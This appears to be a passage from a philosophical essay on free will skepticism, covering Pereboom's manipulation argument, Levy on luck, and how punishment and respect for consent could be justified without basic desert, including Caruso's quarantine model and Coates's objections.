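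Eddy Nahmias raised another worry, that readers may imagine the neuroscientists would increase the dose if Plum were a better man. Pereboom therefore adds that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

These changes answer the objections, but they also make Case 1 more like an ordinary bad mood. People usually blame a man who hits someone after his team loses. Pereboom foresees that some readers will now be unsure whether Plum is blameworthy, and he reminds them that the neuroscientists calculated correctly that 15 units would guarantee the decision. This reminder may not persuade a reader who thinks a bad mood excuses very little.

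Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum doesn't really decide anything in Case 1. He compares it with an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and then produces the matching movements in the man's body. Many philosophers of action deny that the man performs these movements, even though he intended them, because the causal chain passes through someone else's intentional action. Similarly, Plum sets out to make a decision in Case 1, but the neuroscientists make it for him, whereas nobody does this in Case 4.

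Even if Buckareff is right about Case 1, Pereboom could begin with Case 2, which Buckareff does not try to answer. The machine that came into existence by chance is also a problem for Buckareff. He says that a device that takes over Plum's decision would undermine Plum's agency because it carries out its designer's intentions. But a machine with no designer would have the same effect on Plum's brain, so it is unclear why it would undermine his agency any less.

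McKenna is a compatibilist, but he advises other compatibilists against soft-line replies. An opponent can usually rewrite the case to remove whatever difference they find between manipulation and ordinary determinism. To prevent this, compatibilists would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the deterministic causes of a free action, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do that.

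### The hard-line reply

McKenna instead accepts that the cases are alike and challenges the verdict on Case 1. A bold version of this hard-line reply is that manipulated Plum is fully responsible, much as Frankfurt thought a manipulated addict might be. McKenna defends the weaker claim that it is not clear that Plum isn't responsible.

He reaches it by going through the cases in reverse. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man with a normal childhood, who can feel remorse, resentment and pride. A fair-minded person who is undecided about determinism shouldn't assume that Plum is responsible, or that he isn't. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should be equally undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 1.

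This view conflicts with many people's strong intuition that a man can't deserve blame for a decision that scientists produced by pressing a button. But intuitions about manipulation vary from case to case. *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism* (Coates 2007) describes a gangster who offers a desperate young man $2,500 to murder someone, knowing that the sum guarantees he will do it. Few people would excuse the young man. Defenders of Pereboom can reply that this is the wrong kind of manipulation, but they then need to explain what makes the button different.

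According to Caruso, Pereboom answers McKenna by distinguishing two ways of being undecided about Case 4. Some people think the question has no answer that further thought could reveal. Others are still looking for considerations that would settle it, which Pereboom thinks is the more reasonable attitude. For them, Case 1 may be such a consideration, because it vividly shows how a person's decision can come from causes he knows nothing about.

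McKenna concedes that Case 1 has some force, but he thinks other cases support the opposite conclusion. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She grew up believing that life is precious and shouldn't be wasted. She didn't choose the experience that gave her this outlook, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would call her free and responsible. McKenna thinks real lives like hers should carry more weight than science fiction. Pereboom admits that such reactions count against his view, but he thinks people can celebrate Ann's achievements without holding that she deserves praise for them.

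Ann's case may be better evidence about autonomy than about desert. She lives by values she has examined and made her own, and it would be odd to say that someone else should run her life because a childhood tragedy shaped those values. It is less obvious that she deserves a reward for having them. A person could accept her as a model of autonomy and still agree with Pereboom about Plum.

Pereboom's cases show that someone can meet the usual compatibilist conditions and still seem, to many people, not to deserve blame. He doesn't claim that his argument is "rationally coercive", and a compatibilist can have different intuitions about Plum without being irrational.

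### Levy on luck

Compatibilists might also say that Plum in Case 4 had decades to improve his character. Neil Levy's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in detail, is partly an answer to this. Levy distinguishes constitutive luck, which is luck in a person's traits and dispositions, from present luck, which is luck in the circumstances around the time of an action. The thief's greed is constitutive luck, while his bad mood that morning or his failure to think of the owner may be present luck.

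On Levy's account, something is a matter of luck for a person only if it matters to them and they have no direct control over it. It must also be something that could easily have failed to happen, such as a lottery win, or a trait that varies among people, such as genius. He then argues as follows:

1. Every morally significant action results from constitutive luck, present luck or both.
2. Each kind of luck takes away moral responsibility.
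3. So nobody is morally responsible for any morally significant action.

Levy writes, "We cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck." Suppose that when the thief was young, he went to a talk about honesty that might have changed him. Whether it did depended on the traits he already had and on whether he happened to be paying attention.

Levy adds that people often do wrong out of ignorance that isn't their fault. A sixteenth-century surgeon who infected a patient by not washing his hands wasn't to blame, because nobody yet knew about germs. Levy thinks blameless ignorance is much more common than philosophers suppose, and that it often extends to people's moral views.

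A compatibilist will reject the second premise. It is also odd to make luck in traits depend on how people differ. If everyone were equally tempted by unattended wallets, the thief's weakness would not make him unlucky compared with anyone else, but he would have no more control over having it than he does now. The lack of control therefore seems to be what matters, and Strawson, Pereboom and their critics already disagree about whether that rules out desert.

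### Life without basic desert

Pereboom calls himself an optimistic skeptic because he thinks people could live well without believing in basic desert, and perhaps better than they do now. He mostly adopts compatibilist accounts of how people think and act, and uses them for purposes unrelated to desert.

Some philosophers argue that people can't rationally deliberate unless they believe that several options are really open to them, and that determinists can't consistently believe this. According to Caruso, Pereboom thinks that more modest conditions are enough. The person must not be certain what they will do, and must not believe that anything they regard as settled rules out one of the options. They must also believe that if deliberating led them to judge one option best, they would normally take it as a result.

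The second condition deals with an example from Peter van Inwagen. A man in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which. He is uncertain which door he will leave by, but he can't rationally deliberate about it, because he doesn't believe that choosing a door would get him through it.

Ruth can meet both conditions even if she is convinced that her decision has causes she can't control. An AI's prediction doesn't change this as long as she doesn't know about it. If the AI told her what she would decide and she became certain that it was right, then on Pereboom's account she could no longer deliberate rationally.

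Skeptics do not have to be fatalists either. Sommers (2005), in *Free Will Skepticism in Action*, points out that Oedipus was going to kill his father whatever he chose. A skeptic, by contrast, believes that choices and effort have large effects. An aspiring novelist therefore still has a good reason to work, because the book will not get written otherwise.

Skeptics about desert can also keep judgments of right and wrong, with some changes. Sommers thinks that Hitler's acts were evil and that the Allies were right to stop him, even though he did not ultimately deserve to suffer. Pereboom gives the example of a psychopath whose disorder made him unable to avoid deceiving someone. The deception still seems wrong. Pereboom accepts that determinism may threaten moral obligation, but he keeps a weaker use of "ought". Telling an abusive husband that he ought to stop can be a way of recommending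 that he stop, which makes sense if the recommendation might help to change him.

Pereboom also proposes that an action is wrong when it is so much worse than the alternatives that someone would be justified in protesting against actions of that type. The protest is meant to protect people, reconcile them or improve the wrongdoer's character. One drawback, which he acknowledges, is that he can't then say that protest is appropriate because the action was wrong, which is the explanation most people would give.

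The same aims support a forward-looking kind of responsibility. The owner of the wallet can ask the thief why he took it and whether he thought it was right. If his answer shows that he is inclined to steal, she can ask him to change. This is worth doing because he can recognise reasons and act on them. Pereboom takes this condition from Fischer and Ravizza and uses it for a conversation about the future. For a kleptomaniac, treatment may be more useful than questions.

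Bruce Waller, another skeptic, adds what he calls take-charge responsibility. A person can take charge of organising a conference, or of their own life, without deserving blame if it goes badly. This kind of responsibility is close to the ordinary idea of autonomy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that people deeply value exercising it.

### Love without resentment

Pereboom agrees with P. F. Strawson that taking the objective attitude to everyone would damage relationships, but he denies that skeptics have to adopt it. In Caruso's summary, Pereboom holds that resentment always comes with a belief that its target deserves it, so a skeptic who expresses resentment is inconsistent. Hurt, disappointment, sorrow and concern for the other person don't depend on that belief, and he thinks expressing them often works better because it is less likely to make the other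 person defensive. Even fury can be appropriate in self-defence, since bears and wolves feel it without any idea of desert.

Pereboom bases friendship on loving-kindness. A friend who loves in this way commits himself to helping when the other is in dire need, and Pereboom describes this commitment as a recommendation that the friend makes to himself and resolves to honour. If the friend seems likely to break it, the other can protest. This leaves most of a friendship intact, though someone whose friend has betrayed them may feel that sorrow and protest don't fully express what is wrong. Pereboom admits that nobody yet knows whether people would be happier living like this.

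Sommers is more comfortable with the objective attitude than Pereboom is. He recommends it towards scheming colleagues and suggests that a skeptic may think of Hitler as a terrible disaster, like a tsunami. Sommers is writing about mass murderers, not patients, but a skeptic who saw everyone this way would have little reason to care what Ruth had decided, because a tsunami has no reasons and can't refuse anything. Pereboom's version gives her doctors a reason to talk to her, because she can understand and answer them.

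This skepticism may also be very hard to believe for long. Galen Strawson imagines that you go to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note and find someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you, and he thinks it will still seem so even if you accept his argument. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says that the impossibility of free will can be proved with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept it himself.

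### Ruth and blame

Suppose Ruth's refusal is foolish. She is competent and knows the facts, but she has always expected the worst from doctors, and she gives the side effects far too much weight. A skeptic will say that she deserves no blame for this and doesn't deserve to die early because of it. If the skeptic is right, nobody can justify leaving her untreated on the ground that she brought it on herself.

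However, that was never a good reason to respect her decision, and losing it does not show that anyone may overrule her. Parents overrule small children without blaming them, and most people accept that adults may make choices for which they do blame them. On Pereboom's view, a doctor could ask Ruth why she is refusing, tell her that he thinks it is a mistake, and recommend that she change her mind. None of this requires him to think that she deserves blame, or gives him permission to go ahead without her agreement. (Whether she can give or refuse valid consent at all, if she lacks the free will that basic desert requires, is a separate question.)

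Pereboom does keep a right to liberty, and he counts respect for people's rights as a good consequence in itself. Forcing the treatment on Ruth would therefore be bad in one way, even if she were later glad to have had it. But he accepts that, on a view like his, it could be better to violate one right to prevent more violations, so other goods may outweigh a right. His denial of basic desert does not settle how much Ruth's liberty counts against ten good years of life.

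## Punishment without desert

A judge who sends a burglar to prison may want to keep him out of other people's houses, discourage other burglars, reform him, and give him what he deserves. Only the last aim requires basic desert. But many legal systems also use desert to decide whom they may punish and how severely, so abandoning it would affect those decisions as well as removing one aim of punishment.

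### Retributivism

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom stress in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society* that this justification does not depend on punishment making anyone safer or improving the offender.

Retributivism is appealing because it can explain common judgments about punishment. If a murderer escapes abroad and lives happily until he dies, many people think something has gone wrong, even if he never hurts anyone again. Retributivists can explain that he didn't get the punishment he deserved. They can also explain why a court may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, and why twenty years in prison is too much for stealing a wallet, however many thefts the sentence would deter.

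Retributivism also differs from revenge. Caruso (2023), in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, quotes the retributivist Alec Walen, who says that vengeance is about the victim and retribution is about what the wrongdoer deserves. A retributivist can therefore reject a robbery victim's demand that the robber be executed. Retributivists disagree about what desert requires. Michael Moore thinks there is a duty to punish the guilty. According to Caruso, most contemporary retributivists hold only that desert is enough to justify punishment, and that other considerations, such as cost, can outweigh it.

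The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of most US states, uses desert to set both a minimum and a maximum for punishment. Sentences must fall within a range proportionate to the gravity of the offence, the harm to victims and the offender's blameworthiness. Courts may pursue rehabilitation, deterrence and incapacitation only within that range. If nobody deserves anything in the basic sense, both limits lose their justification.

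### The epistemic argument

Anyone who accepts the skeptics' arguments about luck and manipulation will reject retributivism outright. The epistemic argument is meant for people who are merely unsure:

1. Punishment deliberately does people serious harm. It takes away their liberty, often costs them their jobs and relationships, and in some countries kills them.
2. Deliberately doing serious harm requires a justification that meets a high standard of proof.
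3. Retributivists justify the harm by claiming that offenders have the free will that basic desert requires.
4. Both the libertarian and the compatibilist defences of that claim face serious objections that nobody has resolved.
5. So the claim does not meet the standard, and retributive punishment is unjustified even if the claim happens to be true.

Caruso sets the standard at proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. A jury that thinks a man is 60 percent likely to be guilty must acquit him. On this argument, a state that is 60 percent sure that people can deserve to suffer should likewise not make them suffer on that ground. Better evidence may be enough to settle a purely theoretical dispute, but Caruso, following Michael Corrado, holds that the standard should rise when a mistake would hurt someone.

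Raff Donelson objects that if there is a duty to punish the guilty, failing to punish them is also a wrong, so uncertainty counts against not punishing as well as against punishing. Caruso answers that most retributivists don't believe in such a duty, and that because punishment is so severe, the burden of proof is on those who want to inflict it. This is a good answer to everyone except retributivists like Moore, who do believe in the duty.

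A more general difficulty is that any system for locking people up relies on some disputed moral claim. Caruso's own alternative relies on a right of self-defence, and philosophers disagree about how far that right extends. He can reply that nearly everyone accepts some such right, while the dispute about free will has gone on since antiquity. That's true, but a skeptic who uses the epistemic argument should then be cautious about stretching self-defence to cover unusual cases.

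### The quarantine model

Skeptics could justify punishment by its deterrent effect alone. The usual objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that this would permit very harsh sentences, or the punishment of innocent people, whenever they deterred enough crime. Pereboom and Caruso therefore start from self-defence and an analogy with infectious disease:

1. Many people who carry a dangerous disease did nothing to deserve having it or to deserve confinement.
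2. It is still sometimes permissible to quarantine them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others from serious harm.
3. A violent offender also threatens serious harm, and on the skeptical view he deserves confinement no more than the carrier does.
4. The right that permits quarantine therefore permits the state to confine him as well.

Self-defence also restricts what the state may do. Someone who can stop an attacker by locking a door may not shoot him. On Caruso's version of the model, the state may limit a person's liberty only to counter a significant threat that this person poses, and only in proportion to the danger. It must use the least restrictive measures that will protect others, which he calls the principle of least infringement. A cold does not justify quarantine, and the café thief would probably need supervision at most. Where confinement is necessary,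 conditions should be as close to ordinary life as security allows.

Rehabilitation follows from the same analogy. Doctors try to cure the people they quarantine, and Pereboom and Caruso think fairness requires the state to make a similar effort for the people it detains.

Caruso adds a further stage, which gives his public health-quarantine model its name. Health authorities resort to quarantine when earlier measures have failed, and he thinks the same is true of prisons. In his view, criminal justice should mainly aim to prevent crime by addressing causes such as poverty, homelessness, poor education and untreated mental illness. A retributivist can support these policies too, but has no reason to regard them as the main purpose of the system.

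The analogy is imperfect because a carrier can infect people whatever she decides to do, while an offender usually has to decide to hurt someone. This difference matters a great deal when the state wants to act before a crime.

### A murderer who is no longer dangerous

Martin killed his brother to inherit the family house. He had no quarrel with anyone else. He is now frail and full of regret, and every expert who has examined him is certain that he will never hurt anyone again.

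A retributivist will say that Martin deserves a severe but not unlimited punishment. On the quarantine model, the state has no grounds for confining him, because doing so would protect nobody from him. The state could still ask him to account for what he did and to make what amends he can.

In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick (2023) argues that results like this fail to respect victims. In her example, Brock drugs and sexually assaults Aaliyah, a fellow student. The trial frightens him so much that the judge decides he is no longer a threat and lets him go. In a second version, he spends a year in a pleasant prison and returns to the same small college, where Aaliyah can't avoid him in class.

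Caruso replies that the model would probably confine Brock, because sexual offenders often reoffend. He cites a study of 53 campuses in which serial perpetrators committed more than 87 percent of the sexual assaults involving alcohol. The state could also keep Brock away from Aaliyah's college to protect her from further harm. These answers work if Brock is still dangerous or his presence would harm her, but neither is true of Martin. Caruso needs his other reply for Martin's case, that victims have no right to see an offender suffer if he does not deserve to. I think a skeptic has to accept this, even if it is unwelcome.

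Releasing Martin could also encourage other people who want to kill just one relative. Vilhauer's *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers* explains that Pereboom welcomes deterrence as a by-product of confining dangerous people, but would not make confinement harsher to deter others. That by-product is lost if the state never confines Martin. In practice, a man who kills for a house has usually shown that he is dangerous, and experts can rarely be certain that he has changed. But if Martin really is safe, defenders of the model must either accept his release or find a separate justification for deterrence.

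### A forecast of murder

Joan has done nothing wrong. A forecasting system with a good record predicts, with 80 percent confidence, that she will kill someone within a year.

A desert requirement rules out punishing Joan, but it doesn't strictly rule out detaining her for some other reason. Caruso repeats an example from his work with Pereboom, in which someone has drugged a man against his will. The man will almost certainly kill someone during the week the drug lasts. There is no antidote, and monitoring him wouldn't be enough because he is so strong. Caruso says that the retributivists he has asked would all detain the man until the drug wore off. They can't think he deserves it, so they must accept some other justification for detention and explain why it doesn't apply to Joan.

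The quarantine model seems to face a more serious problem, because health authorities act before a carrier infects anyone. McCormick also finds Caruso's appeal to innocence puzzling. Without basic desert, everyone is innocent, including murderers, so it is unclear why the state may confine a murderer but not Joan.

Caruso answers that a person can also be innocent in the ordinary sense of not having committed the crime. If Fred shot Bertrand, the state may not confine Sally for it, because she is no threat. This explains why courts would still have to establish who committed a crime, but it doesn't help Joan, who is a threat according to the forecast.

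Caruso has several other reasons for leaving her free. Governments would probably misuse a power to detain people who had committed no crime. Screening people for violent tendencies could be very invasive, and current methods often pick out harmless people. He compares the causes of violence to a combination lock with twenty dials, which stays shut even when nineteen are set correctly. He also adopts Jean Floud and Warren Young's idea that anyone who has not committed a crime is entitled to be presumed harmless.

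These are good reasons to distrust existing methods, but they become weaker as forecasts improve. If Joan's forecast is accurate, detaining a hundred people like her would stop about eighty who would have killed someone and confine about twenty who never would have. Health authorities quarantine people exposed to a serious disease when their chance of having caught it is much lower than 80 percent. If the analogy with disease were all that mattered, the state should detain her.

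Caruso's better reason is that Joan responds to reasons. The drug has taken this capacity away from the man in his example, but the police could still talk to Joan, warn her or offer her help. Caruso thinks that competent people should generally have the liberty to commit a crime before the state may confine them. He argues partly that nobody can tell in advance which reasons will move her, but an accurate enough forecast would undermine this point. His argument would then rest on the claim that someone who can decide against killing should have the chance to do so, even if she probably won't.

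The state could warn the likely victim or keep watch on Joan without detaining her. If she makes a serious threat or starts planning an attack, that may itself be a crime. But the case against detaining her comes from respect for people who can reason, which Caruso adds to the quarantine analogy. Leaving her free puts the people she might kill at risk, and they have rights too.

### Smilansky on the cost of humane prisons

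In *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, Saul Smilansky argued that skepticism defeats itself in practice. If offenders don't deserve confinement and society confines them for its own benefit, it owes them compensation, which must be very generous because the wrong is so serious. According to Kimberly Ferzan's review in Jotwell, Smilansky thinks prisons would have to resemble "five-star hotels" and provide "opulent entertainment", which he calls "funishment". Prison would no longer deter people, and some would commit crimes to get in. Law-abiding citizens would have to pay for these prisons and also endure the crime.

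One reply is that society should stop improving prisons when the improvements begin to cause more crime. Smilansky anticipates this and, as Vilhauer explains, thinks that skeptics who settle the matter by appeal to good consequences have given up their distinctive complaint that punishment is unjust to the people who suffer it. Neil Levy answers that a skeptic can be a utilitarian, since many objections to utilitarianism rely on the idea of desert that skeptics reject.

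It is also doubtful that society owes offenders so much. Vilhauer's *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation* discusses Smilansky's example of air pollution. Everyone deserves clean air simply as a person, and someone with polluted air deserves compensation unless they did something to deserve the pollution. If nobody can deserve to lose their liberty, every prisoner seems to have a similar claim. But a dangerous prisoner, unlike someone who breathes polluted air, is the source of the threat. If a sleepwalker comes at his wife with a knife and she locks him in the spare room, she should let him out when it is safe, but she doesn't owe him a luxurious room. The state likewise owes prisoners decent conditions, and perhaps help when they leave, which is far less than a five-star hotel.

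Vilhauer nevertheless thinks Smilansky has found a real problem, because even ordinary quarantine needs some deterrence. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, some commentators proposed paying people to stay in quarantine. If the payment had been high enough, some very poor people might have exposed themselves to the virus to get it. Most people are too frightened of Ebola to do this, but a potential criminal may not mind committing the crime, so prison has to be less pleasant than quarantine. This extra unpleasantness is meant to deter other people, so self-defence against the prisoner does not obviously justify it.

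Vilhauer's solution is to ask what people could rationally consent to. He borrows from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Someone who might turn out to be either a prisoner or a victim of crime would plausibly accept some deterrent punishment but reject cruel or pointless punishment. This approach would also give the state a reason to punish Martin, which the quarantine model does not.

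### C. S. Lewis and Herbert Morris on treatment

C. S. Lewis argued in his essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949) that desert is the only connection between punishment and justice. Anyone can ask whether a sentence is just. But if punishment is replaced by treatment, the only questions are whether it works and whether the offender needs it, and those are left to experts. A thief who would have gone home after a six-month sentence is instead held until the experts say he is better. Lewis thought kindly motives made this worse, because people who believe they are helping have no reason to stop.

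This is a powerful objection to a system that holds people until they have reformed. The quarantine model instead limits detention by the danger a person poses to others. The café thief could go home even if he were still dishonest, because the risk of another stolen wallet doesn't justify keeping him. The state has no right to make him complete his treatment.

Lewis's worry still applies to more dangerous people. The quarantine model permits confining someone indefinitely if nobody can rehabilitate them and the safety of others requires it. For example, a 22-year-old man might have badly injured a stranger in a fight, and experts might think he will probably do something similar again. A court that punished him according to desert might give him four years. Under quarantine he could be held for the rest of his life because of a forecast that he would find hard to disprove while confined.

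Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, thinks the greatest danger of forward-looking punishment is a moderate, systematic lowering of the standards for prosecution and conviction, rather than the occasional scapegoat. Caruso would still require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because he thinks the state may not confine people who pose no threat. But a prosecutor who thinks only about danger may not care much whether a clearly violent suspect committed the crime in question.

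Herbert Morris argued in *Persons and Punishment* (1968) that people have a right to be punished. He thought the law gives everyone protection in return for self-restraint. A thief enjoys the protection without accepting the restraint, and punishment removes this unfair advantage. Morris compared this with a society that treats crimes as symptoms of disease, where what happens to people no longer depends on their choices and there is no reason to wait until they have done something wrong before treating them. He concluded that the right to be punished follows from a more basic right to be treated as a person.

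Skeptics can keep much of this. Caruso says that when offenders can reason, the state should respond to them in ways that make use of their rationality and self-government. He quotes Vilhauer's proposal to respect people "as rational agents rather than as free agents". But skeptics can't say that the thief deserves to suffer for taking an unfair advantage.

A fixed sentence also has an appeal that does not depend on desert. The prisoner knows when it will end, and he can serve it without letting anyone change his character. He might reasonably prefer five years in prison to treatment of uncertain length by experts who want to improve him, even if he doubts that he deserves either.

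### Brain treatment in exchange for release

*Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* examines treatments that act on offenders' brains or minds to make them less likely to reoffend. Many people accept what Thomas Douglas calls the consent requirement, that the state may give an offender such a treatment only with his valid consent. Some of them think the state may still offer him a shorter sentence if he agrees. Much of the debate is about chemical castration, the use of drugs to reduce sex offenders' sex drive.

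Suppose Adam is serving ten years for rape and can leave after four if he takes the drug. Critics such as William Green argue that he can't consent freely because prison is such a bad alternative. But someone with a fatal illness may have to choose between death and a very unpleasant treatment, and doctors still accept their consent. Having only bad options is therefore not enough to make consent invalid.

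A better version of the objection is that other people have restricted Adam's options, while an illness has restricted the patient's. Even so, the state may be making him an offer rather than a threat. Robert Nozick distinguishes the two by comparing the proposal with a baseline, which is what would normally happen without it. A highwayman who demands a traveller's purse at gunpoint leaves her worse off than her baseline, because she can no longer keep both her purse and her life. Someone who offers to buy the purse leaves her free to keep both. If Adam's baseline is ten years in prison, the drug gives him an extra option. But if the judge would normally have given him four years, and chose ten to make him accept the drug, the proposal is a threat.

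Retributivists can use desert to decide how long Adam's sentence should have been. On the quarantine model, the length of his confinement depends on how dangerous he is. If the drug made him safe, the state would have to release him, but if he refused it and nothing else worked, he might never be released. McCormick discusses people diagnosed with psychopathy and argues that a choice between therapy and lifelong confinement is clearly not voluntary.

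Caruso replies that the state should not confine anyone for a diagnosis alone. He thinks people should keep the right to refuse therapy, but the state should keep the right to protect others from them. He compares this to American public schools, which may not require a child to take medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but may exclude the child for bad behaviour. The comparison understates the pressure on a prisoner to accept therapy, since an excluded child can usually go to another school.

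John McMillan thinks offers can be coercive, and Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller think they can't, but all three believe that an offender's consent to this sort of offer can be valid. That seems right if Adam understands the drug, if his confinement would be justified anyway, and if he suffers no extra penalty for refusing. A fixed sentence makes the last two conditions much easier to check. It also gives him a realistic way to refuse, which is a good reason to limit the length of confinement even if nobody deserves a particular sentence.

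### Limits without desert

Desert has been an unreliable protection in practice. Caruso points out that people disagree widely about how much punishment each crime deserves, and that their opinions change with events. Alice Ristroph suggests, for example, that opinions about what penalty someone deserves for smuggling dangerous items onto aeroplanes probably changed dramatically after September 11, 2001. But desert at least gives a prisoner an argument against a sentence that would be useful to everyone else. A theory without desert needs some other reason to limit what the state may do to him.

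Some limits on punishment don't depend on what people deserve for their actions. Vilhauer thinks that nobody could deserve the most painful punishment possible, even if people had free will, so something else must explain why inflicting it is wrong. Pereboom counts respect for rights as a good consequence, so he can appeal to a right against such treatment. Vilhauer objects that this approach might require the state to frame a few judges for denying defendants due process, if punishing them would frighten many other officials into respecting it. He wants some rights to be absolute, and derives them from what people deserve as persons, whatever they have done. Smilansky doubts that skeptics about free will can secure such protections.

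Someone who is unsure about desert could also use it only as an upper limit on punishment, so that the state never punishes an offender more than he would deserve if anyone deserved anything. The epistemic argument doesn't count against this, because its high standard of proof applies to harming people, not to sparing them.

Ruth threatens nobody by refusing treatment, so self-defence gives no one a reason to force it on her. But a rule about protecting other people leaves open whether anyone may override her refusal for her own good. If overriding it is wrong, that must be because Ruth has a claim to decide for herself, and skeptics need to show that she can have this claim without the free will they deny.

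## Whether consent needs the same free will as blame

Pereboom and Caruso want to give up basic desert but keep respecting people's choices. Coates (2018), in *Hard incompatibilism and the participant attitude*, argues that they can't do both. He claims that if hard incompatibilism is true, nobody can bind themselves by a promise, consent loses its significance, and paternalism is not even *pro tanto* wrong. (Something is pro tanto wrong if there is a moral reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh.) On this view, a doctor who forced the treatment on Ruth might be mistaken about her interests, but her refusal would give him no separate reason to stop.

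Other followers of P. F. Strawson had argued that skepticism would spoil love and friendship, which Pereboom denies. Coates mostly leaves that dispute aside and looks at ordinary dealings, in which people promise to help, give permission, and expect others to let them make their own mistakes. A compatibilist can accept his whole argument and keep consent, because if compatibilism is true, most adults have the one kind of agency that consent and blame both require. The argument threatens consent only for someone who also agrees with Pereboom about desert.

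### The excuses that blame and consent share

If a gunman makes a cashier empty the till and sign her car over to him, hardly anyone would blame her for handing over the shop's money or say that he now owns the car. A man too drunk to follow a conversation can't validly sell his house, and people make some allowance for the insults he shouts. A five-year-old can't consent to an operation, or deserve what an adult would deserve for hitting someone. Coates thinks the best explanation for these parallels is that blame and consent depend on the same kind of agency. On this view, if nobody has the agency that blame requires, nobody can give valid consent either.

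Doctors and courts do treat the two together to some extent. According to *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, the common law understands the mind as a collection of capacities to know, remember, reason, decide and act, and courts and clinicians presume free will unless there is evidence against it. But Pereboom thinks people have all of those capacities. Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, want doctors to consider free will when they assess whether a patient is competent. They draw on Frankfurt's account, which doesn't require anyone to be the ultimate origin of their desires.

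The conditions for valid consent and for blame also overlap less than Coates needs. Most people blame a drunk driver because he decided to start drinking, but that decision doesn't validate what he agrees to while drunk. Teachers blame a ten-year-old for bullying, but no surgeon would operate on her with only her consent. The cashier's agency is unimpaired, since she takes the gun seriously and does what most people would advise. She escapes blame because handing over the money was reasonable. She still owns her car for a different reason, which is that people can't acquire property by threatening its owner.

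### What consent permits

Coates's second argument is about the effects of consent. A woman who agrees to a boxing match allows her opponent to break her nose, and someone who agrees to donate a kidney allows a surgeon to cut out a healthy organ. Their choices open them to painful treatment that would otherwise wrong them. On the ordinary view, a thief's choice to steal similarly opens him to blame and punishment. Skeptics say the thief's choice can't have this effect because he was not its ultimate source, but the boxer was not the ultimate source of her choice either.

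People can bear moral burdens that don't result from their choices, as when a passer-by has to ruin his clothes to pull a child out of a pond. Coates agrees that skeptics can accept such duties. His argument concerns burdens that arise only because someone has exercised their agency in a particular way.

Ruth's refusal doesn't create a burden of this kind. She already has a claim against being cut open, and she keeps it by refusing. If consent had no force, surgeons would lose the permission it gives them without gaining any right to operate on her. Coates's conclusion about consent therefore threatens her less than his conclusion about paternalism. A small child also has a claim against being cut open, but her parents may have her appendix removed even if she objects. If adults lack the agency that distinguishes them from children, perhaps a doctor may operate on Ruth despite her refusal.

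To resist this, skeptics have to say that it can be wrong to interfere with a person's disastrous choice even though she is not morally responsible for it. Coates points out that they would be committed to this claim, but it is not obviously implausible. Adults differ from small children in what they can understand and plan, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

### Mustard's promise

The third argument borrows Pereboom's method. Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who manipulate a man called Plum into murder, and Coates imagines them manipulating a man called Mustard into promising to drive his neighbour to hospital every week for a year. Mustard has all the rational capacities that compatibilists think responsibility requires. In a version that follows Pereboom's second case, the neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he would reason his way to this promise. If the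 promise does not bind him, and nothing relevant changes as the cases move step by step to a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, then no promise binds anyone in such a world. Coates focuses on promises but explains how to extend the argument to consent.

He intends this to leave skeptics with a dilemma:

- If Mustard is not bound, the reasoning that excuses Plum also cancels everybody's promises and consent.
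- If Mustard is bound, people can take on serious obligations through choices for which they are not morally responsible. Skeptics must then explain why such a choice can create an obligation but can't make anyone deserve blame.

A skeptic might say that Mustard is not bound but ordinary people are, because manipulation differs in some way from a normal upbringing. Coates answers that a compatibilist could use the same difference to argue that Plum is blameless when neuroscientists manipulate him and guilty when they don't.

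### Whether only blame needs an ultimate source

Perhaps blame requires both reasons-responsiveness and sourcehood, while consent requires only reasons-responsiveness. Delirious people and young children could then neither be blamed nor give consent because they lack reasons-responsiveness. The fact that they are exempt from blame and unable to consent therefore wouldn't show that consent also requires sourcehood.

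Skeptics can say this because they don't think people lack all control. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) agrees with Dennett, a compatibilist, that people could still shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways if those actions were causally determined. He denies only that they would have the control required for basic desert.

Coates replies by asking why blame would need sourcehood. He believes skeptics rely on something like the idea that it would be unfair to burden people so seriously for choices that did not ultimately originate in them. But a promise or an agreement can burden someone just as seriously, so if serious burdens require sourcehood, consent requires it too.

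Skeptics object to any burden, large or small, that rests on basic desert alone. The size of the burden doesn't seem to be their reason. On the quarantine model, the state may confine a dangerous man for years although he is not the ultimate source of anything, while the Basic Argument counts against even a mild scolding if its only justification is that the person deserves it.

Pereboom's later work also gives them an answer to Coates's second argument. In *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), he argues that people are liable to defensive harm mainly because they wrongfully pose a threat. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that someone can do this "without being morally responsible for doing so". If he is right, a person's own conduct can make them liable to serious harm even though they are not responsible for that conduct. The book has no chapter on consent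 or promising, so this answer is an application of his view, not a reply he makes to Coates.

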